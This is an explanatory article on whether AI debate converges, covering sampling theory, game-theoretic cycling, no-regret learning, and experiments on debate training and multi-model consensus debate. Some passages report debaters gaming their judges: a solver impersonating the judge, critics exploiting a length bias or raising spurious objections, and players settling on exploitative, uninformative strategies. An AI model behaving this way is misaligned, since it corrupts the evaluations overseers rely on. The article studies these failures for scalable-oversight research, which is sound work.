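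In a debate, the sampler would have to run again for every reply. It takes less compute for each copy to start from its own previous argument and attempt a few revisions in response to its opponent's latest one. Given the chain rule, each accepted or rejected revision leaves the target distribution unchanged, so the debate still converges to it when the copies take turns, provided that the revisions can eventually reach every argument. Attempting fewer revisions per turn only slows convergence.

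### Arguments out of reach

A language model normally gives every token some positive probability, so it could produce any argument up to a given length. Plain sampling therefore satisfies the theorem's requirement that every pair be reachable, although a given pair may take far longer to appear than any real debate lasts.

Many systems, however, use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. The sauces example shows the possible effect if each sauce is one token, each rare combination has probability 0.01, and β is 1. In that case, someone who has mustard on a burger chooses mayonnaise for the fries about 3% of the time, and someone who has mayonnaise on a burger does so about 94% of the time.

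| Probability kept | Effect on mayonnaise with both foods |
|---|---|
| 98% | The sampler can reach it and leave it |
| 95% | The sampler can leave it but never return |
| 90% | The sampler can neither reach it nor leave it |

With 95% kept, the most coherent combination eventually disappears from every run, although it should make up 30% of the long-run distribution. With 90% kept, the first choice permanently determines the group of sauces. A debater's cutoff could likewise remove an argument as a reply to one objection while leaving it available as an opening, and a reader could not tell from the transcripts that it was missing.

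Refusals and stock phrases cause a different problem. A model told to defend a harmful or plainly false proposition may decline, and under the theory that refusal has to count as one of the model's possible arguments. If a refusal by one copy makes the other likely to refuse too, the debate may stay stuck on refusals for a long time, as the sampler does on mayonnaise.

Raising β makes refusals more common, because a refusal often has fixed wording while a real argument can take many forms. Suppose that a copy refuses 5% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise chooses among 1,000 equally likely arguments. At β = 2, whole-argument sampling increases the refusal rate to 73%. An experimenter can discard refusals and draw again. If the remaining probabilities keep their proportions, the debate then converges to the target restricted to pairs in which both copies argue.

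## What changes when each copy is rewarded for winning?

The sampling result of Qiu and colleagues depends on the copies sharing an objective, which they no longer do when each is rewarded for winning. In a zero-sum debate, the judge's verdict is the reward, and taking turns no longer guarantees that the exchange settles. But if both sides learn in a suitable way, their average behaviour over many debates still converges.

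The reward usually acts through training. After each batch of debates, the trainer adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce the arguments that won. Any convergence is therefore in a debater's strategy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its arguments.

### A debate with opposed payoffs

Suppose that the judge of the high-street debate sides with the copy in favour whenever both copies discuss the same topic, because the objection has then received an answer. If the topics differ, the objection stands and the copy against wins. The chance that the copy in favour wins is:

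| | Against: safety | Against: trade |
|---|---|---|
| For: safety | 1 | 0 |
| For: trade | 0 | 1 |

Game theorists call this game matching pennies, after a version in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they don't.

A best response is a strategy with the highest payoff against the opponent's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. No single pair of arguments is an equilibrium here, because the loser could always have won by changing topic. The only equilibrium is for each copy to choose its topic by tossing a fair coin, and each then wins half the time.

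Regret is the difference between a player's results and those of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the copy in favour argues safety in ten debates and its opponent argues trade in seven of them, the copy in favour wins only the other three. It would have won seven by always arguing trade, so its regret is four wins, or 0.4 per debate.

### Exact best responses never settle

If both copies start on safety and take turns giving their best response to the other's latest argument, the copy against moves to trade and the copy in favour follows. The copy against then moves back to safety, and the copy in favour follows again. After these four replies they are back where they began, and they repeat the cycle forever.

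If they answer at the same time, they pass through the same four pairs in the same order, one pair per round. In the two-topic debate with a shared payoff, by contrast, taking turns is enough:

| | In turn | At once |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies gain when the topics match | Settles on one topic | Settles if the openings match, otherwise swaps topics forever |
| One gains when they match, the other when they differ | Cycles every two rounds | Cycles every four rounds |

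Timing still affects who wins. Copies that answer simultaneously win alternate rounds. If they take turns and the judge reads both answers at the end of a round, the copy that speaks last wins every time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a zero-sum game neither player loses by committing to a strategy first. This holds if a copy announces only the probabilities it will use to choose its answer, such as a coin toss, but not if it reveals the result.

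Random errors don't restore the target distribution either. Suppose each copy gives its best response 90% of the time and the other argument 10% of the time. The mix of pairs then settles, but the topics match in 90% of pairs after the copy in favour speaks and in only 10% after its opponent speaks. No joint distribution fits both reply rules. In the loop test from the previous section, the two products that should be equal are 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, which differ by a factor of 6,561. The chain rule condition fails because the copies are rewarded for opposite outcomes, so a more consistent language model wouldn't help.

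The copies will cycle only if the argument the judge finds most convincing from each side depends on what the other side argues. If the judge finds the safety argument for closing the street the most convincing one whatever the reply, the copy in favour will keep making it, and its opponent will settle on the best available answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would likewise be the most convincing strategy whatever the opponent argued.

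### Why the average can converge

Let x be the strategy of the copy in favour, y the strategy of its opponent, and u(x, y) the chance that the copy in favour wins. The copies play T debates with strategies x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, …, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ. Suppose that each copy's regret per debate is at most ε. For the copy in favour, this means that

max u(x, ȳ) − (1/T) Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) ≤ ε,

where the maximum is over all strategies x. The average ȳ can stand in for the opponent's whole history because facing each past strategy equally often has the same expected result as facing their average. For the copy against, similarly,

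(1/T) Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min u(x̄, y) ≤ ε.

Adding the two lines cancels the actual results and leaves

max u(x, ȳ) − min u(x̄, y) ≤ 2ε.

The left-hand side is the duality gap, the total that the two copies could gain if each switched to a best response against the other's average strategy. It is zero only at an equilibrium. If regret per debate shrinks towards zero, the average strategies must approach equilibrium, even if the strategies themselves keep changing.

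Learning rules with this property are called no-regret algorithms. A common one, multiplicative weights, gradually shifts probability toward the arguments that would have done better so far. Always giving the best response to the latest argument is not a no-regret algorithm, although in matching pennies it produces a cycle that spends equal time on all four pairs, which happens to match the equilibrium.

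Suppose the copy in favour wins only half the time when both argue about trade. At equilibrium, each copy now argues safety a third of the time. The best responses haven't changed, so copies that answer at once still go through the four pairs equally often, and each argues safety half the time. The duality gap stays at 0.25 however long they continue.

Convergence of the average strategy is less useful for a language model than for a table of probabilities, because averaging the weights of several trained networks doesn't generally average their behaviour. To use the average strategy, a trainer would have to keep the earlier versions of the model and pick one at random for each debate. The final version alone might be far from equilibrium.

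### Circles and spirals

Learning by small steps can be worked out exactly for matching pennies. Write the two copies' chances of arguing safety as ½ + x and ½ + y, so that x and y are now single numbers and the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. The copy in favour wins with probability

(½ + x)(½ + y) + (½ − x)(½ − y) = ½ + 2xy.

It therefore wants to raise xy, and its opponent wants to lower it. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, studied games of this kind without limits on x and y. Each player takes gradient steps, which change its own number in the direction that helps it most. With step size η, simultaneous steps are

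x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx.

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so the players spiral outward, moving further from equilibrium with every step.

If the players alternate, the second one responds to the first one's new position, and its step becomes y′ = y − ηx′. The quantity

x² + y² + ηxy

then never changes. For any η below 2 this keeps the players on an ellipse around the equilibrium, so they neither run away from it nor approach it.

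Alternation also makes the average converge quickly. Each step changes y by −ηx′, so the sum of the new values of x is the total change in y divided by −η. Because y stays bounded, that sum does too, so the average of x after T steps is at most a constant divided by T in absolute value.

To make the latest strategies converge, the players need a different kind of step. In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, works out which direction would help from there, and then goes back and takes its real step in that direction. This table gives the distance from equilibrium for players who start at x = 1, y = 0 with η = ½:

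| Steps | Simultaneous | Alternating | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 9.31 | 1.14 | 0.13 |

The alternating players stay between about 0.89 and 1.15 forever.

Other methods have the same effect. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists optimistic versions of gradient steps and of multiplicative weights, which use the latest change in the gradient to anticipate the next one. *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent* (2026) adds another, negative momentum, in which each step partly reverses the previous one. Negative momentum combined with alternating steps shrinks the distance by a roughly constant factor each time.

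In a real debate, probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so x and y can't go beyond ±½ and a spiral must stop growing there. With suitable step sizes, the average converges even when both players update at once. For simultaneous gradient steps, the known upper bound on the duality gap is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves a rate of 1/T for alternating steps, so halving the bound takes only twice as many. This result applies when some equilibrium gives every choice a positive probability, as in matching pennies.

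Some learning algorithms converge when players take turns updating but not when they update at the same time. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) proves this for a variant of regret matching, a method that favours the choices a player most regrets not having made. In the counterexample, which adds a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors, players who update at the same time make identical changes, drop the fourth option after the first update and never try it again. Two copies of one model that start with the same habits could end up making matching changes in a similar way.

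### Learning to debate when the arguments are too many to list

Ordinary no-regret algorithms keep a weight for every option, which is impossible when the options are all the things a debater could write. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to avoid this problem. It treats debate as a repeated game with a fixed payoff for each pair of arguments, and assumes that each player can consult an oracle, a procedure that finds the best argument against everything the opponent has said so far.

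An exact oracle is not enough. A copy that always chose the topic with the best record in matching pennies would be predictable, and its opponent could win every debate. Chen and colleagues therefore use a smooth oracle, which adds random noise to each argument's record before picking the best. Their main algorithm uses it as follows:

- The learner considers simple changes to its past play, such as "always use argument k" or "use k wherever you used i".
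- For each of many random draws of noise, the oracle finds the change that would have gained most.
- The learner combines these changes into a mixture, and plays a strategy that the mixture leaves as it is.

After T debates with N possible arguments, the learner's regret is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(T ln N). This holds for the ordinary regret defined above and for internal regret, which measures what a player would have gained by switching from one particular argument to another every time they used the first. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary regret is enough for zero-sum games, so a simpler algorithm, which follows the noisy record directly, would be enough for most debates.

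The guarantee is meaningful for language because it depends on the logarithm of N. If an argument is a string of 500 bits, there are N = 2⁵⁰⁰ possible arguments, but ln N is only about 347. Leaving aside the constant, regret per debate falls to 0.1 after some 35,000 debates. However, the guarantee also requires an oracle that finds the best of the 2⁵⁰⁰ arguments, which no language model can do reliably.

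Their experiment tested a much looser setup. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Each debate lasted up to five rounds, and after each round the judge gave a probability for each answer. To imitate a smooth oracle, Chen and colleagues added noise to the probabilities that the debaters saw, had the debaters sample their words at a temperature of 0.8 instead of always choosing the most likely one, or did both. With both changes, the judge chose the correct answer more often than in the control debates (p = 0.045).

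That is weak evidence, because the experiment compared three kinds of noise with the control, and a standard correction for three comparisons would require p below about 0.017. The experiment also didn't test the theorem, since the debaters didn't learn from one debate to the next and nobody measured their regret. Within each debate, the judge almost always asked to continue, and its probabilities moved clearly apart only in the fifth round, when the prompt told it to decide.

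The theory also assumes the debaters know the payoffs, but debaters in training must discover what persuades the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies that problem. In its model, each debate concerns a new question, and the debaters don't know the judge's rule and receive one verdict per debate. Success means proposing few wrong answers over the whole sequence of debates.

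When the debaters already know the judge's rule, trying to win leads the proposer to the correct answer. When they have to learn the rule, Lechner and colleagues find problems on which opposed debaters can't learn it at all, while cooperating debaters make only a constant number of mistakes. An opponent who wants to win has no reason to choose arguments whose verdicts would be informative about the rule. Lechner and colleagues also argue that opposed debaters should minimize regret rather than count losses.

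### Two rounds of self-play in 2024

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. The debaters defended opposite answers to a question about a story the judge couldn't see. Each gave two speeches, at the same time as its opponent.

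The team first trained the model to imitate existing debates. The model then debated itself, writing two alternative speeches at each of one side's turns. For each speech, the team estimated how confident the judge would end up in that side. They then trained the model on these pairs to prefer the more persuasive speech, using a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons instead of running full reinforcement learning.

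In a tournament among versions saved at different stages of training, the model trained only by imitation had an estimated win rate of 31% against an average opponent, and the fully trained model had 67%. Head to head, the fully trained model beat the imitation-only model 82.5% of the time. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points.

This training had not settled. The team ran only two iterations of self-play, too few to reveal a cycle, and found signs that more would improve the results. The second iteration started again from the imitation-only model and trained on the data from both iterations. In theory, this should discourage cycling, because it is closer to learning from a history of opponents than to responding only to the latest one.

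The debaters may also have had little reason to cycle. The judge was just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and couldn't answer the other, and nearly as accurate when it read two arguments written independently (75% compared with 77%). If a speech persuades the judge equally well whatever the opponent says, the best speech doesn't depend on the opponent, and learning to win is more like two separate tasks than like matching pennies.

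### Reinforcement learning in 2026

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether debate training converges. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution in one role and criticized it in the other. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and judged each exchange eight times, voting each time for the solver or the critic. Each role's reward was its share of the eight votes.

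Both roles used the same weights, and every training step included examples of both, so the two sides learned at the same time. To keep training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of the rate used in single-player training.

Two players can keep changing while neither gains on the other, so a steady win rate wouldn't have shown that the strategies had settled. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested each version of the solver against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for each critic. Later critics did better against the same solver for roughly the first quarter of training, and later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through. After that, the team found no consistent gains by either side and no clear cycling.

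In the xy game, players who circle the equilibrium in small steps keep gaining against a fixed recent opponent, even though their overall win rate doesn't improve. The absence of such gains in these tests is therefore evidence against a steady cycle. But the tests compared versions only 5% of training apart, so the gains from a very slow cycle could be too small to distinguish from noise. Testing late critics against much earlier solvers would help rule that out.

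With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Without one, it peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the solver learned tricks such as impersonating the judge. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Accuracy may have stayed stable with a critic because a correct solution tends to do better than a wrong one against any critic, so the solver can learn something that doesn't depend on its opponent.

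Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of the problems. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to attack every solution, but the reward led both to behave the same way.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A game can also settle this way, when one side finds an argument that nearly always works. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think that without such restrictions, debaters trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the solver became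 more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

### Does the opponent need to learn?

If the critic's learning matters little, a trainer could keep the critic fixed and avoid the two-player problem. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training any model. For each of 28 coding, proof and puzzle questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored each solution alongside each of its critiques. Picking the best of n solutions, and the most damaging of m critiques for each, imitates a solver and a critic under pressure to win. Raising n increases the pressure on the solver, and raising m increases it on the critic.

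Adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate on average and reduced overfitting to the judge on the coding and proof questions. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues consider it essential that both sides learn, because in their preliminary runs, training against a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic.

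The two results may be compatible. Selecting among 50 solutions can exploit only the critic's weaknesses that the model already hits by chance, while long training can teach the solver new exploits that work on every question. A fixed critic could therefore be adequate at first and fail later. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a learning critic might start to matter once the solver has overfitted to the fixed one.

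Training the players in turns doesn't ensure a useful result either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover, which breaks a claim into smaller claims, against an estimator, which gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. Although the game favours honest provers in theory, the players settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Both players were one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, so stronger models might do better, but Guan and Hou argue that size alone doesn't explain the failure. They attribute it to a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what the models learn through gradient-based training.

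## What happens when language models are run through repeated rounds?

Researchers have run many debates between language models that were not specially trained to debate. When the debaters had fixed sides, the one that spoke last usually did better. When they could change their answers, they often agreed after one exchange, but their final answer was often no better than a vote taken before the debate. Qiu and colleagues cite gains from both formats, though their own model describes neither.

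### Fixed sides and the last word

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran fixed-side debates with both kinds of timing. They used 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and then a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose a side.

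All the debaters could read the earlier rounds, and in the sequential debates the second speaker also had the last word. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 debates between each pair of models in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini.

This fits the matching-pennies example in the previous section, where the last speaker could always win. But the design leaves the size of the advantage uncertain. Before each sequential debate, the opening speaker chose a side and its opponent took the other. The experimenters described a judge whose character conflicted with the opening speaker's own views, and the models often changed sides to suit this judge. The actual judge had no such character and was told to be objective.

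The opening speaker therefore often defended a side it had earlier rejected, to please a fictional judge. When both models in a pairing chose the same side, that side opened both of their debates, so some of the second speaker's advantage may have come from the side it was defending.

A model's persuasiveness does seem to depend on which side it argues. Before the debates, Carro and colleagues asked each model for its own view several times, in different words. In the simultaneous debates, where every model argued both sides, all four models were more persuasive when defending the view they had expressed. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

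Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' views. It chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing, so its verdicts may have largely reflected a view it held before the debate began. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

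### A neutral copy as the audience

*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) reports the experiment closest to Qiu and colleagues' procedure. Two copies of one model argued opposite sides of a statement, alternating for two turns each. A third copy, with no assigned side, rated its agreement with the statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. The statements came from the Political Compass, a political questionnaire, with some misinformation and nonsense added, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

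The team also asked each model for its rating twenty times without a debate, to see how much it varied by itself. In English, the results were:

| Model | Standard deviation of repeated ratings | Average shift after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 2.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.18 | 3.45 |
| Llama 3.1, smallest version | 0.09 | 8.82 |
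| Qwen2 72B | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 0.09 | 1.72 |
| Jais 13B | 0.00 | 5.56 |

The smallest Llama and Jais changed their ratings the most, though each had given almost the same rating every time when asked repeatedly. A model that answers consistently therefore won't necessarily keep its answer after hearing an argument. By contrast, Qwen2 72B's ratings changed less after a debate than they varied without one.

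The models held their views on sexuality and morality more firmly than those on economics and society. The subject also mattered for twenty people who read debates on a smaller set of questions. None changed their rating on abortion rights, but they were easier to persuade about misinformation and nonsense.

In a second set of debates, the copy defending the neutral copy's original view argued badly on purpose. The average shift rose from 1.85 to 4.79 for Mistral Large and from 2.49 to 3.39 for GPT-4. The quality of the defence made little difference for the larger Llama, whose average shift rose from 3.45 to 3.60.

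In the prompts that Rennard and colleagues published, the copy that disagrees with the statement always opens and the copy that agrees always closes. If speaking last is an advantage, ratings would shift towards agreement regardless of the arguments. Running each debate in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from that of the arguments. The neutral copy gave only one rating before the debate and one after it, so the experiment also can't show whether its opinion had settled.

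### Turn order when debaters may change their minds

Consensus debate has a different order effect, because a debater can adopt the verdict it has just read. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured this with 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now several generations old, chose among five verdicts, such as "not at fault" or "everyone is at fault".

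When the models answered simultaneously, each pair agreed on at least half of the dilemmas before any exchange. The pairs differed greatly in who gave way on the rest:

| Pair | Dilemmas in which each model changed its first verdict | No agreement after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT and Gemini | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

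GPT seemed almost impossible to persuade in these debates, but much easier to persuade when the models took turns. The two models agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT did. When neither saw the other's verdict, they agreed 66% of the time, so reading GPT's verdict seems to have made Claude less likely to agree with it.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates inertia, the tendency to repeat one's own last verdict, from conformity, the tendency to follow a verdict that another model has just given in the same round. Inertia multiplied the odds of repeating a verdict by 8.3 for GPT, 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. Each verdict from another model in the same round multiplied the odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2 for GPT and 5.2 for Gemini, but by only 1.03 for Claude. GPT readily adopted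 another model's verdict before giving its own, but rarely abandoned a verdict it had already given.

The sampling theory does not account for inertia, which can keep simultaneous arguments on related subjects, as in the earlier example of debaters who repeat themselves. GPT's inertia suggests that real debaters may persist a great deal, although their verdicts may persist more than their arguments.

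A consensus debate also ends as soon as the models agree, so the first speaker's influence has no time to fade. More than 70% of debates among all three models ended in "not at fault" when GPT spoke first and Claude third. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Models that change their verdicts more often don't always reach agreement more often. In one variant, the prompt gave agreement the same weight as correctness, and every model changed its verdict more often. The share of simultaneous debates without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT and Gemini, but rose slightly, from 11.5% to 12.9%, for Claude and Gemini. Claude and Gemini are the two models that change verdicts readily, so they may have kept disagreeing by swapping verdicts, as the copies in the two-topic debate swapped topics. Counting the swaps would show whether this explains the result.

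Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, shows a similar pattern. It changed its verdict in about 45% of dilemmas, yet failed to reach agreement in 28–31% of its debates, and both rates were the highest of any model.

### Why agreement need not improve the answer

Much of the early enthusiasm for consensus debate came from experiments by Du and colleagues (2023), who reported that it made answers more accurate. But several copies can also improve on one copy by voting, without reading each other's work. To separate the effect of debate from that of voting, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates among five copies with a majority vote on their first answers. They used seven sets of questions and three patterns of communication, with two, three or five rounds of debate.

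| Model | One copy | Vote before any debate | Best kind of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

These accuracies are averages over all seven sets, and debate did better than the vote on some of them. With Qwen on professional medicine, for example, every kind of debate scored between 80.5% and 81.6%, against 79.4% for the vote. On average, though, voting on the initial answers without a debate was more accurate and took less computation.

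Choi and colleagues explain this with a Dirichlet-multinomial model, in which each copy's beliefs are a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The copy gives each answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After reading a round of answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

For example, suppose each of five copies starts with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is correct with probability 0.6. If four of the five answer correctly, every copy's probability rises to (3 + 4) / (5 + 5) = 0.7. If only two do, it falls to 0.5. The expected number of correct answers is three, so the expected probability after the round is still 0.6.

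In general, let p be a copy's probability of answering correctly, A its total weight and N the number of answers it reads. If those answers are correct with average probability p, the expected probability after the round is

(Ap + Np) / (A + N) = p.

The copy's belief therefore has the martingale property described earlier. Debate may help on one question and hurt on another, but it doesn't raise expected accuracy. This property holds if all the copies start with the same beliefs and read every answer. The same mathematics applies to the earlier example of debaters who chose topics in proportion to how often each had come up in all previous arguments.

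A vote, however, works best when the copies make independent mistakes. If five copies are each correct 60% of the time, independently, the majority is correct 68% of the time. If debate then makes all five agree but individual accuracy stays at 60%, the vote's accuracy falls to 60%, because every copy gives the same answer. If every copy instead adopts the majority's answer, individual accuracy rises to 68%, but the vote's accuracy doesn't change. Debate doesn't improve on the first vote in either case.

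The vote lost the most accuracy in arithmetic with Qwen, where one copy was correct 81% of the time and the first vote was correct 99% of the time. When every copy read every answer, the vote was correct 76% of the time after two rounds and 67% after five. If the copies had reached full agreement without any change in individual accuracy, the vote would have fallen only to about 81%, so the exchange probably made some copies worse at this task. That conflicts with the martingale model, although Choi and colleagues describe average individual accuracy as essentially flat across rounds.

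The Dirichlet-multinomial model also doesn't explain why the copies come to agree. Under this model, if five copies start from the same beliefs, the chance that two of them give different answers falls by less than 30%, however long they debate. But the copies in Du and colleagues' experiments tended to agree within a few rounds. A different rule, in which each copy adopts the answer of a randomly chosen copy, would also leave average accuracy unchanged but would eventually make them all agree. So unchanged average accuracy doesn't show that the copies weigh evidence as the Dirichlet-multinomial model assumes.

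A debate raises accuracy only if something in it favours correct answers. Choi and colleagues tested an ideal version in which a copy never changes a correct answer, and average accuracy with Qwen reached 82.9% after five rounds. That version requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical version, in which a copy keeps any answer that matched the majority, reached 76.3% after two rounds. That was about three points better than ordinary debate, but slightly below the 76.9% from voting on the initial answers.

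### A proof that debate beats voting

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their debaters are language models that evaluate other models' answers and try to agree on an evaluation, so this too is consensus debate. In their theory, each debater has beliefs about a latent concept θ, a way of understanding the task. After reading the others' responses z₁, …, zₙ to a task x, its belief in θ is proportional to

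P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).

They prove that debate is more accurate than the initial vote if several assumptions hold. The main ones are:

- The true concept gives a debater a better chance of answering correctly than any other concept.
- The task itself is more probable under the true concept than under any other.
- The debaters' responses are independent of each other once the concept is fixed.
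- At least one initial response is more probable under the true concept than under any other.

Hu and colleagues disagree with Choi and colleagues about whether correct answers have an advantage. In Choi and colleagues' martingale model, a wrong answer influences a model that reads it as much as a correct one does. Under Hu and colleagues' theory, the task itself is evidence for the true concept, and one response based on that concept can start to spread it. The choice between the theories therefore depends on whether the models recognize good reasoning when they read it.

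But the assumptions don't guarantee that good reasoning wins. Suppose there are two concepts, the true one and a misconception, and a debater considers them equally likely after reading the task. If one response is twice as probable under the true concept and four are each twice as probable under the misconception, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of the misconception. If all five responses were uninformative, the odds would stay even.

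This example contradicts the first of the two theorems as stated, which says that a set of responses in which at least one points to the true concept always produces better answers than a set in which none do. The counterexample still holds if the task slightly favours the true concept, as the assumptions require. With two concepts, the theorem would hold if the two sets were otherwise identical. In the example, debate reinforces the majority's mistake and does no better than a vote.

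The independence assumption is also doubtful after the first round, because every debater has then read the same transcript. If four debaters repeat a point they all took from the fifth, a reader who treats the five responses as independent counts the point five times. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail if the debaters copy each other or share strong biases.

Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu had warned of such an echo chamber in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), one of the works from which Hu and colleagues take the idea of latent concepts. They argued that models with similar abilities or similar answers (copies of one model are the extreme case) tend to converge on the majority's opinion, even when it is a misconception they share from their training.

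Experiments by Hu and colleagues gave mixed results. On LLMBar, a test of how well models evaluate answers, debate beat the vote for all four models, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. On BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, debate beat the vote by less than a point with two models, but accuracy fell from 81.8% with the vote to 74.0% with debate for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 76.6% to 72.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A theorem that predicts a gain under general conditions doesn't explain these losses, so some of its assumptions must have failed for those two models on BIG-Bench.

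### Stopping when the answers stabilize

Hu and colleagues also proposed a rule for ending debates. After each round, they count how many debaters are correct on each question and fit a curve to the counts. The curve can have two peaks, for instance one for questions that nearly all debaters get right and another for questions that nearly all get wrong. They compare it with the previous round's curve using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The debates stop once this gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

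This rule comes close to the sampling theory's idea of convergence, because it looks for a distribution that has stopped changing. But it tracks the number of correct debaters, which gives little information about their arguments. If debaters switch from right to wrong on ten questions and from wrong to right on ten similar ones, the curve looks the same. As defined, the rule also requires the correct answers, so it could be used to set the number of rounds on a test set, but not to decide when to end a debate about a question nobody has answered.

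The rule would also miss slow change. In the earlier two-topic debate at β = 4, the mix of topics changes by far less than the 0.05 threshold each round, so the rule would end the debate thousands of rounds too early.

### Changing an answer without an opponent

A model may change its answer after a debate simply because someone asked it again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then answered again under three separate conditions:

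| What the copy received | Changed its answer | Individual accuracy on these questions | Accuracy of the vote on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| A request to reconsider | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

More than a third of the answers changed when copies reconsidered privately, and seeing the others' answers raised that share by only ten percentage points. The full exchange improved individual accuracy and used 57% more tokens than private reconsideration, but the vote was no more accurate. Relative to private reconsideration, the exchange corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. We would expect no net improvement when copies in the minority join the majority, because their switching doesn't change which answer wins.

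Part of the 37% comes from the wording of the request rather than random variation. On a harder set of 198 questions, Hao and colleagues made three identical first calls per question at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most likely token. The answers still differed in 22% of comparisons. When the prompt included the copy's previous answer, asking it to answer again changed 9% of answers, and asking it to reconsider changed 17%.

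To isolate the influence of other copies, Hao and colleagues took the 3,277 cases in which a copy had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 29.3% of these cases, the copy adopted another copy's answer when it could see the others' answers, which the researchers call strict conformity.

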